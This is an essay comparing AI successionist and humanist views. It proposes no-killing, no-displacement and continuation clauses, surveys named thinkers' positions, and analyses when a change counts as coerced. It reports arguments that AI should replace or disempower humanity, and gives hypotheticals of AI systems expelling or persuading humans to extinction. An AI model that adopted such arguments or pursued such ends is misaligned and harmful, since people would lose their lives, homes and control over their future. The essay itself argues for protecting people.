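# Non-coercion and protected human survival as common ground between AI successionists and humanists

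## The two camps and the minimum they might share

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or acceptable, for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the view, which has gained followers among technologists, especially in San Francisco, as AI systems have grown more capable. Humanists, in this debate, believe that humans should remain and keep shaping the future. They can be religious or secular.

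The two camps disagree about what would make the future worth having, but almost nobody in either thinks that anyone may murder people to make room for machines. They might also agree on a broader rule that nobody may force humans out and that humans who wish to carry on must be protected. That depends on what each camp is committed to, and both include people with a wide range of views.

The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes successionists as people "who think that artificial intelligence is our rightful heir" and who would hand over the world even if this led to human extinction. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay on why such ideas spread, uses a broader definition that covers any ideology presenting replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable.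 Because it covers inevitability, this definition can include people who do not want AI to replace humanity. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected the permanent disempowerment of humanity, did not prefer it, and could see no other option. Such people are at the edge of the successionist camp, because expecting an outcome is different from finding it acceptable.

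Humanists also vary in why they object to succession. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future and that succession would in practice happen through force or trickery, but accepts that a much wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. Teslo objects on grounds of self-determination and because most of humanity has not consented. Humanists who care mainly about consent could accept a succession that people had really chosen, but those who care mainly that humans continue to exist could not.

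### Two kinds of succession

In 2026, Rudolf Laine, an essayist critical of successionism, distinguished two senses of "taking humanity's place". In control succession, AI steers the future instead of humans, though humans may still exist. In experiential succession, AI minds replace humans as the beings whose joys and pains make the world worth caring about.

Control succession comes in degrees. Laine thinks the mildest degree is entirely reasonable, because if engineers could build AI systems that nobody can corrupt, societies might govern themselves through institutions better than any human bureaucracy. But Laine worries about the claim that humans should not be choosing at all, even about their own lives.

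In the autumn of 2026 this became a public quarrel over "handover". Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that executives at competing companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wants people to "surrender human free will", and insisted that AI remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and the original charge uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write code has already handed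 it some decisions. Williams (2026) disagrees in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, and infers support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other leaders at the company.

Everyone in the dispute over Anthropic is arguing about a future in which humans survive. In the hopeful version of handover that Teslo describes, people are "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer set. Many who favour handover are horrified by extinction and see it as the outcome that handover would prevent. It is hard to know how many people hold this view of handover as desirable. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours it, but that is the impression of one person who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, and no survey supports it.

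Complete experiential succession also means control succession, because people who no longer exist cannot control anything. But control succession can happen without experiential succession. Humans could lose all say over the future and still live on for a million years as well-kept dependants. Or an AI that feels nothing could take control and humans could then die out, leaving a world that is still active but has no one in it to experience anything. Successionists who care about valuable experience have as much reason to fear that outcome as humanists do.

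Public statements often don't make clear which kind the speaker means. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses the post under the heading "Replacement or Disempowerment?", and the post's wording fits either.

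Experiential succession also requires that a mind can run on a computer. Engineers might build such a digital mind from scratch or copy it from a person. The copying is called uploading. A machine would record the fine structure of someone's brain in enough detail for software to reproduce its workings, with or without the loss of the body. Nobody has uploaded a person, and philosophers dispute whether the result would be that person. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that it would not, because software can run in two places at once. If one copy of you is in France and the other in China, or if one dies and the other lives, then treating both as you leads to a contradiction. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres cites, concludes that pressing the upload button would be an expensive kind of suicide. The duplication argument is strongest when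 two copies actually exist, and defenders of uploading can answer it more easily when only one ever runs.

Some people want wholly new AIs to inherit the world, while a rival group wants transformed or digitised humans to inherit it. Torres complains that talk of "AI successionism" draws attention to the first group and away from the second, which is larger and often dislikes AI successionism intensely. This is a fair point about Silicon Valley, but for someone who wants to stay human, it makes little difference whether the newcomers began as AIs or as humans.

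### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

If experiential succession means that humans disappear, the process, the result, or both could be bad. Torres (2025) calls the process by which the species vanishes Going Extinct and the resulting state Being Extinct. The difference resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death but not mind the thought of no longer existing, or may find that thought terrible even if the death were painless.

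Philosophers disagree about what would make human extinction bad. Some hold that the badness lies wholly in Going Extinct, so if nobody suffered or died early, nothing bad would have happened. Torres calls these equivalence views, because they imply that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. Others hold further-loss views, on which Being Extinct adds losses of its own, such as all the happiness, art and science that would never exist. Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, for instance because it would end human misery or the destruction of the natural world.

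Two imaginary cases show how these views differ. In one, a superintelligent AI releases engineered diseases that kill everyone within a week. In the other, it persuades people with good arguments to have no children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view considers the diseases the worst possible catastrophe and the gradual extinction unobjectionable. Someone with a further-loss view considers both terrible. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, for example, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. A pro-extinctionist would typically welcome the gradual extinction and condemn the diseases, but would still consider the resulting empty world an improvement.

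All three condemn the diseases. Torres calls this common ground the consensus view, which holds that human extinction is bad at least insofar as it brings suffering or involuntary early death. The words "at least" allow each party to add its own view of the state that follows extinction.

Most people who want humanity gone accept this. David Benatar, the best-known living pro-extinctionist, contrasts a "killing-extinction", in which people die against their will, with a "dying-extinction", in which existing people live out their lives and leave no successors. Benatar accepts only the dying kind, and only through a choice not to have children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group that has called for somebody to exterminate humanity with designed pathogens. Torres, who has written a history of the subject, finds almost nobody else who advocates murdering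 everyone. That finding is based on published work, which is good evidence about a small literature but weaker evidence about what people say in informal conversation.

Benatar is not a successionist, so applying this to AI requires some caution. He argues that coming into existence harms whoever comes into existence, which does not support filling the galaxy with digital minds. Claims about what individual successionists concede about killing have to rest on their own writings.

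The consensus view is also only a judgement of value, and judging something bad does not forbid it. A person can hold that killing eight billion people would be very bad and still think that a large enough gain would outweigh it. Further-loss theorists are the most vulnerable to this reasoning, since many of them hold that the losses in Being Extinct are far worse than even the most horrific way of getting there. If AI minds would make up for those losses, or more than make up for them, the gain could outweigh the deaths of the people now alive. Benatar rules out killing, but the consensus view alone does not, so a rule that both camps could rely on has to be a prohibition.

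### Who counts as human

A successionist and a humanist who both sign a statement that human extinction must never happen may have agreed on nothing, because some definitions of "human" could include AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made existential risk a field of study, defined humanity in 2013 as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a superintelligent AI built on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, wrote in 2021 that they would use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants, including non-biological ones, of at least comparable moral status (how much a being's interests count).

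If every member of *Homo sapiens* died and AIs of high moral status survived them as their descendants, humans would be extinct on the ordinary definition. They would not be extinct on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, however many people died during the change, so a treaty against "human extinction" in their sense would not have been broken.

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. A successionist may work hard to prevent final extinction and be quite content with terminal extinction, while telling the public, truthfully by their own definition, that extinction must not happen. Torres calls this a linguistic trick. The charge is too harsh when applied to Greaves and MacAskill, who state their usage openly. There are also decent reasons for that usage, since our descendants a million years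 from now may belong to another species even if AI plays no part. But a definition that is harmless in a philosophy paper can badly mislead people when it is used in a slogan or a law.

In an agreement meant to protect people alive today, "humans" therefore has to mean *Homo sapiens*. Digital minds may have moral claims as strong as anyone's, but those claims need a separate clause.

### The three clauses

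With the word fixed in that way, the proposed minimum runs as follows.

- The no-killing clause: Humans may not be killed to make way for AI.
- The no-displacement clause: Humans may not be forced out of their homes, their bodies or their way of life.
- The continuation clause: Humans who wish to go on living as humans are protected in doing so.

The no-killing clause turns the consensus view into a prohibition. A humanist can accept it out of love for humankind, and Benatar out of respect for the people who already exist. This makes it a candidate for an overlapping consensus, in which each party accepts the same rule for its own moral reasons. The no-displacement clause mentions bodies in order to cover compulsory uploading. If Pigliucci is right, uploading someone by force and destroying the body is killing. Even if he is wrong and the person survives as software, the uploader has still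 forced that person out of a body, which breaks the rule whether or not anyone has settled the philosophy of personal identity.

A hypothetical case shows why the shared minimum needs more than its first clause. An AI administration wants to build data centres in a river valley where forty thousand people live. Its machines carry everyone out without injuring anyone, then level the farms and the town. The administration resettles the inhabitants in apartment blocks five hundred kilometres away, with good food and better doctors than they had before, but forbids them to return, farm or have children. The last of them dies of old age ninety years later.

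The administration has kept the no-killing clause, but it broke the no-displacement clause on the first day. It also broke the continuation clause, because people who wanted to go on with their lives and raise children in them received comfort when they were owed protection. The consensus view only weakly explains what went wrong. Nobody died early, and although the inhabitants' grief is a form of suffering, pleasant enough apartments or enough sedatives would eventually remove it. The inhabitants would still have been expelled.

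The minimum resembles what Torres calls the coexistence view, which permits the creation of posthuman beings (digital or radically enhanced successors) as long as they live alongside ordinary humans and do not replace them. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep humans around. Torres expects posthumans to run the economy, science and politics, while humans contribute nothing and consume resources that posthumans could put to other uses.

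This has some force as a forecast of what powerful beings would do if left to themselves. It does not address whether both camps could accept a rule against doing it, and people do make rules for cases where the strong would otherwise have no reason to hold back. AIs and their backers could keep the no-killing and no-displacement clauses merely by leaving people alone, but the continuation clause requires more, because people who are left alone can still run out of land, income and food.

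## What successionists already grant

Some of the best-known successionists have said things close to the shared minimum, but how far a humanist can rely on these statements depends on the reasons behind them. Suppose a mining company plans to dig around a village. One director tells the villagers that the company will leave their houses standing because knocking them down would be wrong. Another says it will leave them because the lawsuits would cost too much. A third has studied the maps and doesn't expect to find ore under the village. All three sound reassuring, but the second director loses his reason to spare the houses if the company gets the law changed, and the third loses his if geologists later find ore there.

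Successionists who say that AIs will leave humans alone rely on a similar mixture of moral principle, prudence and prediction. If the prediction is correct, people will be safe, but an author who offers only a prediction has not agreed that AIs should leave humans alone.

### Sutton on inevitability and consent

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is probably the most eminent person to defend succession in public. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

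1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

This is a forecast of control succession. If nobody can halt research on humanity's behalf, it will continue until it produces minds cleverer than ours, and those minds will end up with most of the power. Someone who dreads that future could accept every step of this argument. Patel accepted them all and still wanted people to steer the change towards outcomes good for humans. The claim about power is the easiest to doubt. The cleverest people do not run human societies, because law, inheritance and weight of numbers all help decide who does. Since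 the claim is only about what happens "over time", there is also no date by which it could turn out false.

Sutton did not touch on the separate question of whether the new powers may kill or expel anyone until near the end of the conversation. Patel had compared AIs to children, whose parents cannot plan their lives but can still teach them honesty and decency. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares. He then suggested that maybe people should also try to make change "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

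Taken at face value, the remark implies acceptance of both the no-displacement clause and the no-killing clause, since murder is involuntary. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because succession would then happen whether or not humanity as a whole agreed to it. The two ideas are compatible if the world changes regardless but each person decides whether to merge with machines, work beside them or stay out of it. On Sutton's own forecast, those who stay out would see resources and power move elsewhere. Whether a decision made under that pressure is voluntary depends on what counts as coercion.

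Sutton is less supportive of the continuation clause. In the same interview he warned against feeling entitled to have things always go well for us because "we are here first". A guarantee that humans may continue as humans is roughly this kind of entitlement. But he also thought it right for people to pursue goals in their own lives and families, and aggressive for anyone to insist that the whole future go their way. He may therefore object to humans claiming the whole future but accept their keeping part of it. He did not say how large that part should be or who would defend it.

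Sutton's public talks tend to favour peaceful cooperation between humans and AI. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 conference session at which Sutton proposed treating some AIs as citizens, who would work peacefully with humans despite having different goals, as people already do with one another. He said that he wanted to avoid dominance, but also that humans should not resist the rise of AI. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that cooperation is the source of everything good in the world and that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, according to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report by NUS, the university that hosted him. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that three months later he repeated the four steps and added that AI and human flourishing could both come from decentralised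 cooperation.

In Singapore he also explained why he expects AIs to cooperate. He argued that beings respond to their surroundings, so people should build a world in which cooperation comes naturally to an AI. This is sensible advice, but it does not cover a world in which cooperation no longer benefits the AI.

For an essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, the writer David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humans because they had come to dislike having them around. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back, he said, "I think it would be OK". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the essay at length. Sutton had made a similar point in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), saying that the light of human understanding and consciousness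 "can go on without meat humans".

Sutton's answer to Price was conditional, and being at peace with an imagined event is different from recommending it. Still, the question was about extermination, and someone committed to the no-killing clause would have said no whatever the condition. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, but he does not seem to think that a lack of consent would rule it out if the benefit to the universe were large enough.

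### Barnett's peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, goes much further towards the minimum. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he distinguishes peaceful from violent human disempowerment and defends only the peaceful kind. Humans would lose much of their relative wealth, social power, prestige and authority over decisions, and would eventually keep very little. But there would be no major violence or catastrophe, and humans and AIs would go on living together.

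He lists outcomes that would not count as peaceful. AIs might heat the atmosphere until humans could no longer survive in it. They might steal humanity's wealth and leave people much poorer. They might subvert legal and political processes so completely that humans lost all their rights, or later turn hostile and try to annihilate humanity.

Barnett also rules out AIs overheating the atmosphere, which extends the no-killing clause from deaths that AIs intend to deaths they cause as a side effect. AIs might overheat the planet without having anything against humans, simply because they run many computers and don't need cool air. A rule against only deliberate killing would leave out one of the likelier ways for powerful machines to destroy people.

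The exclusions concerning theft and lost rights cover much of the no-displacement clause, because people who keep their property and their standing in court can usually keep their homes. But a government can still lawfully move people and pay them for their houses, as governments do when they build dams. People's bodies are better protected than their homes, since Barnett mentions uploading as one way people might adapt and says that others could enjoy the new wealth and technology as they are.

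For the continuation clause, he borrows a historical comparison from a writer called Beren. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the wealth in almost every society and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries, that class had lost its dominance. Many individual aristocrats still did well, including some who did not invest in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Humanity could similarly shrink in importance while each human grew richer. The comparison depends on the difference between relative and absolute position. A duke whose income doubles while the national income grows fiftyfold is twice as rich, even though he has lost most of his relative standing.

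The comparison supports the claim that a class can lose power without its members becoming poor, but it does not show that this usually happens. Barnett notes that violence sometimes broke out against aristocrats. Russian aristocrats lost their estates after 1917, and many lost their lives. Aristocrats also began with land, whereas most people today live mainly on what they earn, so in an economy run by AIs they would be more like a farm labourer on a duke's estate than like the duke.

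In a comment beneath the essay, Lukas Finnveden raised a different objection to the comparison. He argued that the industrial classes overtook the aristocracy by earning wages and profits, but AIs might not be able to do the same. Anyone can copy an AI, and the number of copies would push wages down to what it costs to run one. Humans, who own everything at the start, would then keep most of it. In reply, Barnett pointed to freed slaves, who mostly received no wealth at emancipation but still gained some independence through paid work. He thought AIs might earn more than their running costs for a while, and perhaps permanently if regulation made new ones expensive to create.

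If Finnveden is right, human owners have less to fear from a lawful transition than the comparison implies. Either way, humans who own nothing would struggle to earn a living, because AIs could live on wages far too low for a person. Barnett discusses a version of this problem, losing a livelihood to competitors who break no rule, in an exchange about farmland. In the essay itself he says only that disempowerment does not necessarily make individual humans worse off. It still could, and the continuation clause is meant to protect them if it does.

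Barnett's grounds for the other two clauses are stronger, because he has both a moral and a prudential argument. On moral grounds, he recommends in replies to readers rules that greatly improve some people's lives without making anyone else significantly worse off, and he compares these rules to the laws against murder and theft. He has also written that human extinction would be a moral disaster for the people alive at the time, even if the AIs that came after them were just as valuable. His prudential argument is that an AI with legal freedoms would not need violence, because it could pursue its goals through trade and contracts, while an AI that humans treated as a slave could gain its freedom only by rebelling.

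Either argument could fail while the other holds. The prudential argument requires humans to act first, by giving AIs freedoms that many humanists would refuse. The moral argument can conflict with another principle in the same essay, that the law should maximise the total welfare of humans and AIs together. With eight billion humans and a trillion AIs, that total could rise even if every human became significantly worse off. The rule against making anyone significantly worse off would forbid this, so a humanist would want to know which principle takes priority.

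### Owners and pensioners

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar picture by forecasting. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", short for emulations, uploaded human minds running in enormous numbers. Ems work so cheaply that ordinary humans can no longer earn a living. Humans retire, mostly away from the crowded em cities, and those who own shares or land quickly become rich because the economy grows so fast. Humans with no assets, insurance or charity to fall back on may starve.

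Hanson expects ems to leave human property mostly alone, much as workers today leave pensioners' savings alone. Pensioners could not defend themselves by force, but the courts and banks that protect their money also protect everyone else's. The blogger guive develops this reasoning in *The case for AI property rights*, arguing that property is secure when everybody expects everybody else to respect it. That expectation is a focal point, meaning a solution that people settle on because each believes the others will. It does not require affection, shared values or a balance of force. If AIs seized what humans owned, every AI would learn that ownership can fail and would have to worry about its own possessions. That risk would protect even humans who did no work and lived entirely on rent.

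This argument works even if AIs care nothing for people, which makes it attractive as a second line of defence. Its weakness is that societies have often robbed one group without frightening the rest. In 1942 the United States government forced Japanese Americans on the west coast into camps, and many lost their farms and shops. Other Americans went on buying and selling houses as before. This was possible because there was an obvious line between the people who lost their property and the people who kept it. The line between humans and AIs would be at least as obvious, so AIs could agree that human property was a special case and go on trusting one another.

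The continuation clause protects anyone who wishes to continue, so it would cover the humans without assets in Hanson's book, whom property rights would not protect. Hanson has not promised these people anything, since he presents the book as an account of what is likely to happen and mostly leaves aside whether it should.

In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a more generous arrangement, though he did not expect it to last. Fully automated companies would do all the work, and humans would use their remaining political power to tax them. The taxes would pay for a comfortable retirement for everyone, including people who own no shares. People who wanted to transform themselves into something more powerful would have to leave the Earth, so the planet would stay a quiet place for ordinary humans. Tame superintelligences might look after us for a while, but Moravec expected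 humans to fade away eventually, as parents do. This did not trouble him, because he thought of the machines as our children and as humanity in a stronger form.

Moravec grants a good deal to the first generations of humans and very little to later ones. A retired person can usually count on a pension for life, but a species has no natural lifespan, so support that lasts "a while" leaves open what happens to people who are still alive, and still want children, when it ends.

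### Those who grant less

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should engineer our own extinction. He holds that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. He also thinks we may soon be able to design artificial creatures whose lives would be better than ours, and that the planet's resources would then do more good supporting them.

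Shiller's argument refers to a small cost, so it does not recommend killing everyone alive, which would be an enormous cost. A gradual end through people having fewer children fits the premise better. Shiller is close to Benatar in that respect, although he values the creatures that come afterwards and Benatar would not. But Shiller's argument, like the consensus view, counts killing as a cost and does not prohibit it. He and the humanists hold opposing views on whether humanity should continue. People who go on having human children use resources that, by his argument, should go to the artificial creatures. The argument also treats humanity as one person deciding what "we" should do, so it does not follow that those in favour may compel those who refuse.

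The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. This definition sets a high standard for the successor's mind but doesn't specify what should happen to humans. A worthy successor might treat people very kindly, and perhaps its moral value would guarantee this, but a humanist who hoped so would be relying on its character. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes Faggella telling Price, in coarser language, that creatures with opposable thumbs will not be the seat of all moral value forever. A person can believe that value will one day lie mostly elsewhere and still accept the shared minimum, under which nobody may force humans out.

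Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress as much as possible. Its founding statement, from 2022, describes life and intelligence as a physical process that spreads by capturing more and more energy. The movement declares no particular allegiance to biology, and Verdon expects intelligence to leave biological bodies behind to reach the stars. None of this requires harming humans. But the statement gives no reason to set aside land and sunlight for people who use them less efficiently, and a person who measures progress by the energy a civilisation captures has no obvious reason to do so.

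Larry Page, who co-founded Google, may have held a similar view. According to Landymore, who draws on a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, Page argued at a birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that people should let the best minds win. The account is second-hand, and it would be unfair to treat a party conversation as a worked-out position. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile essay by Torres, places Page among those who think humans should not resist an AI takeover even if it ends everything they hold dear. Anyone who holds that view has in effect given up the no-killing clause, because a right not to be killed is worth little to people who may not defend themselves.

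The successionists whom Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) would hand over the world even if it meant human extinction. Accepting that risk is different from wanting extinction. But astronauts accept a risk of death for themselves, and surgeons accept one with the patient's consent, while this risk would fall on everyone.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that he had often heard AI researchers complain that people favour humans over AI and say that people should get out of the way. Lanier thought that few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions. His evidence is talk at conferences and dinners, where people like to be provocative, but it suggests that published essays may understate what some successionists would accept.

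The table sets these positions against the three clauses.

| Author | Clause granted | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | No-displacement, as something to aim for; no-killing, but not in every case | Moral preference, with a prediction that cooperation will prevail |
| Barnett | No-killing and most of no-displacement | Moral principle and prudence; only a prediction on continuation |
| Hanson | None as a commitment; expects ems to respect the property of humans who have any | Prediction |
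| guive | Part of no-displacement, through secure property | Prudence |
| Moravec | Continuation, for a limited time | Prediction |
| Shiller | No-killing, by implication; rejects continuation | Moral principle, based on weighing costs |
| Faggella | None in the definition of a worthy successor | None given |
| Verdon | None in the founding statement of e/acc | None given |

Barnett's commitment is the firmest in the table, but in the future he describes, AIs would have to keep it. Many successionists think it is wrong to control AIs or train them to serve human wishes. Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button to switch off a disobedient child. But parents do teach children not to kill, and the law punishes adults who kill. Barnett accepts that society might need to restrict AIs that behave harmfully, much as it restricts people who commit violent crimes. A successionist who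 rejects both teaching AIs not to kill and subjecting them to law has no way to fulfil any of the three clauses.

### What substrate neutrality supports

Most of these authors would defend succession with some form of substrate neutrality, the principle that a mind's worth does not depend on what it is made of. Critics often see this principle as the source of the danger. It can be set out in the following steps.

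- What a mind is made of makes no difference in itself to how much its interests count.
- What does make a difference is the kind of mind it is, for instance whether it can suffer or has preferences about its own future.
- Some future AIs will have minds of the relevant kind.
- Therefore the interests of those AIs will count as much as similar interests of humans.

To support the claims about substrate, Barnett asks why we let a human child grow up, gain an adult's freedoms and use them to become powerful. If the reason is the kind of mind the child develops, an AI with the same kind of mind should have the same freedoms. A humanist could reply that we favour our children partly because they are ours. That seems true of parents, but it would not justify denying freedom to other people's children, so it cannot justify denying it to everyone who isn't human.

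The claim about what future AIs will be like is more open to doubt. Barnett gives two reasons for expecting them to be conscious. Consciousness seems to be widespread among animals, which suggests that it is useful and might arise again in machines that behave similarly. And an agent that acts in the real world needs perception and long-term planning, which may be enough to produce consciousness. Guillaume Corlouer, another commenter on the essay, objected that a system might have all these abilities and feel nothing. Nobody can tell without a working theory of consciousness, and giving moral weight to systems that feel nothing could be a serious mistake. This objection has less force against Barnett's view than against most, because he thinks a being with meaningful preferences matters morally even if it cannot feel pleasure or pain.

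If every step is correct, AIs and humans count equally, but that doesn't permit either to remove the other. Two sisters' lives are worth the same, yet the birth of one would not make up for murdering the other. Nor does a child who comes of age acquire a right to the parents' house. If it is wrong to deny an AI its freedom because of what it is made of, it is equally wrong to take a person's home for that reason.

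In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that aliens more advanced than us, with hopes and dreams like ours, are coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back. We also wouldn't call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The two groups were made of the same stuff and had the same kind of minds, so substrate neutrality was fully satisfied, but that did nothing to justify the colonists in taking their land.

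To get from equality to replacement, a successionist needs further claims. One possible addition is that AIs would have better lives than humans, or more lives for the same resources, and that beings who would make a better world may take the place of those who would make a worse one. Shiller's argument depends on the first claim but doesn't make the second. Sutton's remark about holding the universe back comes closer to the second. This reasoning applies regardless of substrate, so it would equally allow happier humans to displace unhappier ones, or clever humans to displace the rest, and few successionists would defend that.

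Allowing better minds to remove worse ones would also be dangerous for AIs. Engineers, or AIs themselves, would presumably go on to build better minds, and the first generation of AIs would soon be slower and less intelligent than the latest. The AIs that replaced humanity could then expect to be removed themselves within a few years. An AI that foresaw this would have its own reason to want a rule protecting earlier minds from later ones, and that rule would also protect humans.

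Substrate neutrality therefore supports the no-killing and no-displacement clauses as strongly for humans as for AIs. Its support for the continuation clause is weaker, because it protects individual minds and gives no special value to the existence of humans. If people freely stopped having children, a believer in substrate neutrality would have no objection. The principle does protect people who want to have children and raise them as humans, because their wishes count as much as anyone else's. But the wishes of AIs count equally, and AIs could become far more numerous. The principle alone cannot settle how much land and energy each side could then claim.

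## What makes a change coerced

Sutton hopes that people will try to make change voluntary, and the no-displacement clause forbids anyone to force humans out. Both depend on distinguishing forced change from chosen change. This is easy when machines carry forty thousand people out of a valley, but harder when people agree to go, because they may agree under threat, for money, out of desperation, or because someone much cleverer persuaded them.

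Suppose a company wants the land under a town and offers uploading to any resident who gives up their house. The procedure destroys the body, but assume that the person survives as software. A resident called Ines accepts in one of four situations.

- (a) The company has announced that in the spring it will evict everyone who has not uploaded, and Ines has nowhere else to go.
- (b) The company pays a generous sum to anyone who uploads. Those who refuse keep their houses and carry on as before.
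- (c) The town's hospital has closed because its staff left for better jobs elsewhere. Ines needs dialysis three times a week and cannot get it anywhere within reach. As software she would not need kidneys.
- (d) The company's AI, which is far more capable than any human, has talked with Ines for months. It has told her nothing false, and it has convinced her.

Almost everyone would say the company coerces Ines in (a), and few would say so in (b). Philosophers' definitions conflict on (c) and (d), and some have problems even with (a).

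### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He tried to say exactly when one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something, A. In the town example, P is the company, Q is Ines, and A is staying as she is. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if six conditions hold.

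1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

Situation (a) meets all six. But the definition is too narrow for a rule meant to protect people. It requires P to communicate something, so under it, machines that carry people out of a valley do not coerce them. It also requires Q to give in, so the company does not coerce a neighbour of Ines's who refuses to upload and loses his house. Nozick wanted to analyse the choices people make under pressure, and someone whom a machine drags from her home makes no choice. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that other writers count physical force as a second type of coercion, and that some count threats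 that fail. A ban on forced displacement has to cover both physical force and failed threats.

Threats also differ from warnings. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) discusses Nozick's example of an employer who says the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and plans to close only to make a union less attractive. If the employer would prefer to close after such a vote anyway, and only wants the workers to know, it is a warning. Similarly, a power company that leaves Ines's town because it has too few customers, and says so in good time, is warning the residents. It would be threatening them if it left in order to make them upload, even though they would lose power in both cases.

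The six conditions do not separate threats from offers. A travel agent will provide a holiday only if the customer pays, and a robber will spare a passer-by only if she hands over her purse, so the two proposals have the same logical form. Even "your money or your life" could be an offer if it came from a drug company selling an expensive cure. Telling threats from offers requires a baseline, which is the situation we compare against to judge whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. P's proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave Q below the baseline, and otherwise it is an offer. With Q's usual situation as the baseline, the robber's proposal is a threat because refusing it leaves the passer-by worse off than usual, which is not true of a customer who turns down the holiday.

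In (b), a resident who refuses keeps everything she had, so the company is making an offer. Some proposals combine the two. If the company paid everyone who uploaded and evicted everyone who refused, the refusers would end up below the baseline, so the proposal would be a threat no matter how large the payment was.

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. He saw the difficulty and illustrated it with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is that nobody beats him at all. Only the moral baseline explains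 why the slave seems so plainly coerced.

The same thing can happen to whole towns. Suppose companies have already cleared fifty towns along Ines's coast, and everyone now expects hers to be next. Compared with certain eviction, a chance to upload first counts as an offer, so the companies could turn their next threat into an offer by carrying out enough earlier ones. An expected baseline therefore gives people very little protection while powerful newcomers are changing what is normal.

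When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner's proposal is a threat. Ines would rather keep her home, so the company's proposal is also a threat. This gives the right answers here, but it is odd that the recipient's wishes should determine whether the other party is making a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought that if preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should matter in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an employer would then be threatening an idle worker by proposing to stop his pay, since the worker would prefer to get paid for nothing.

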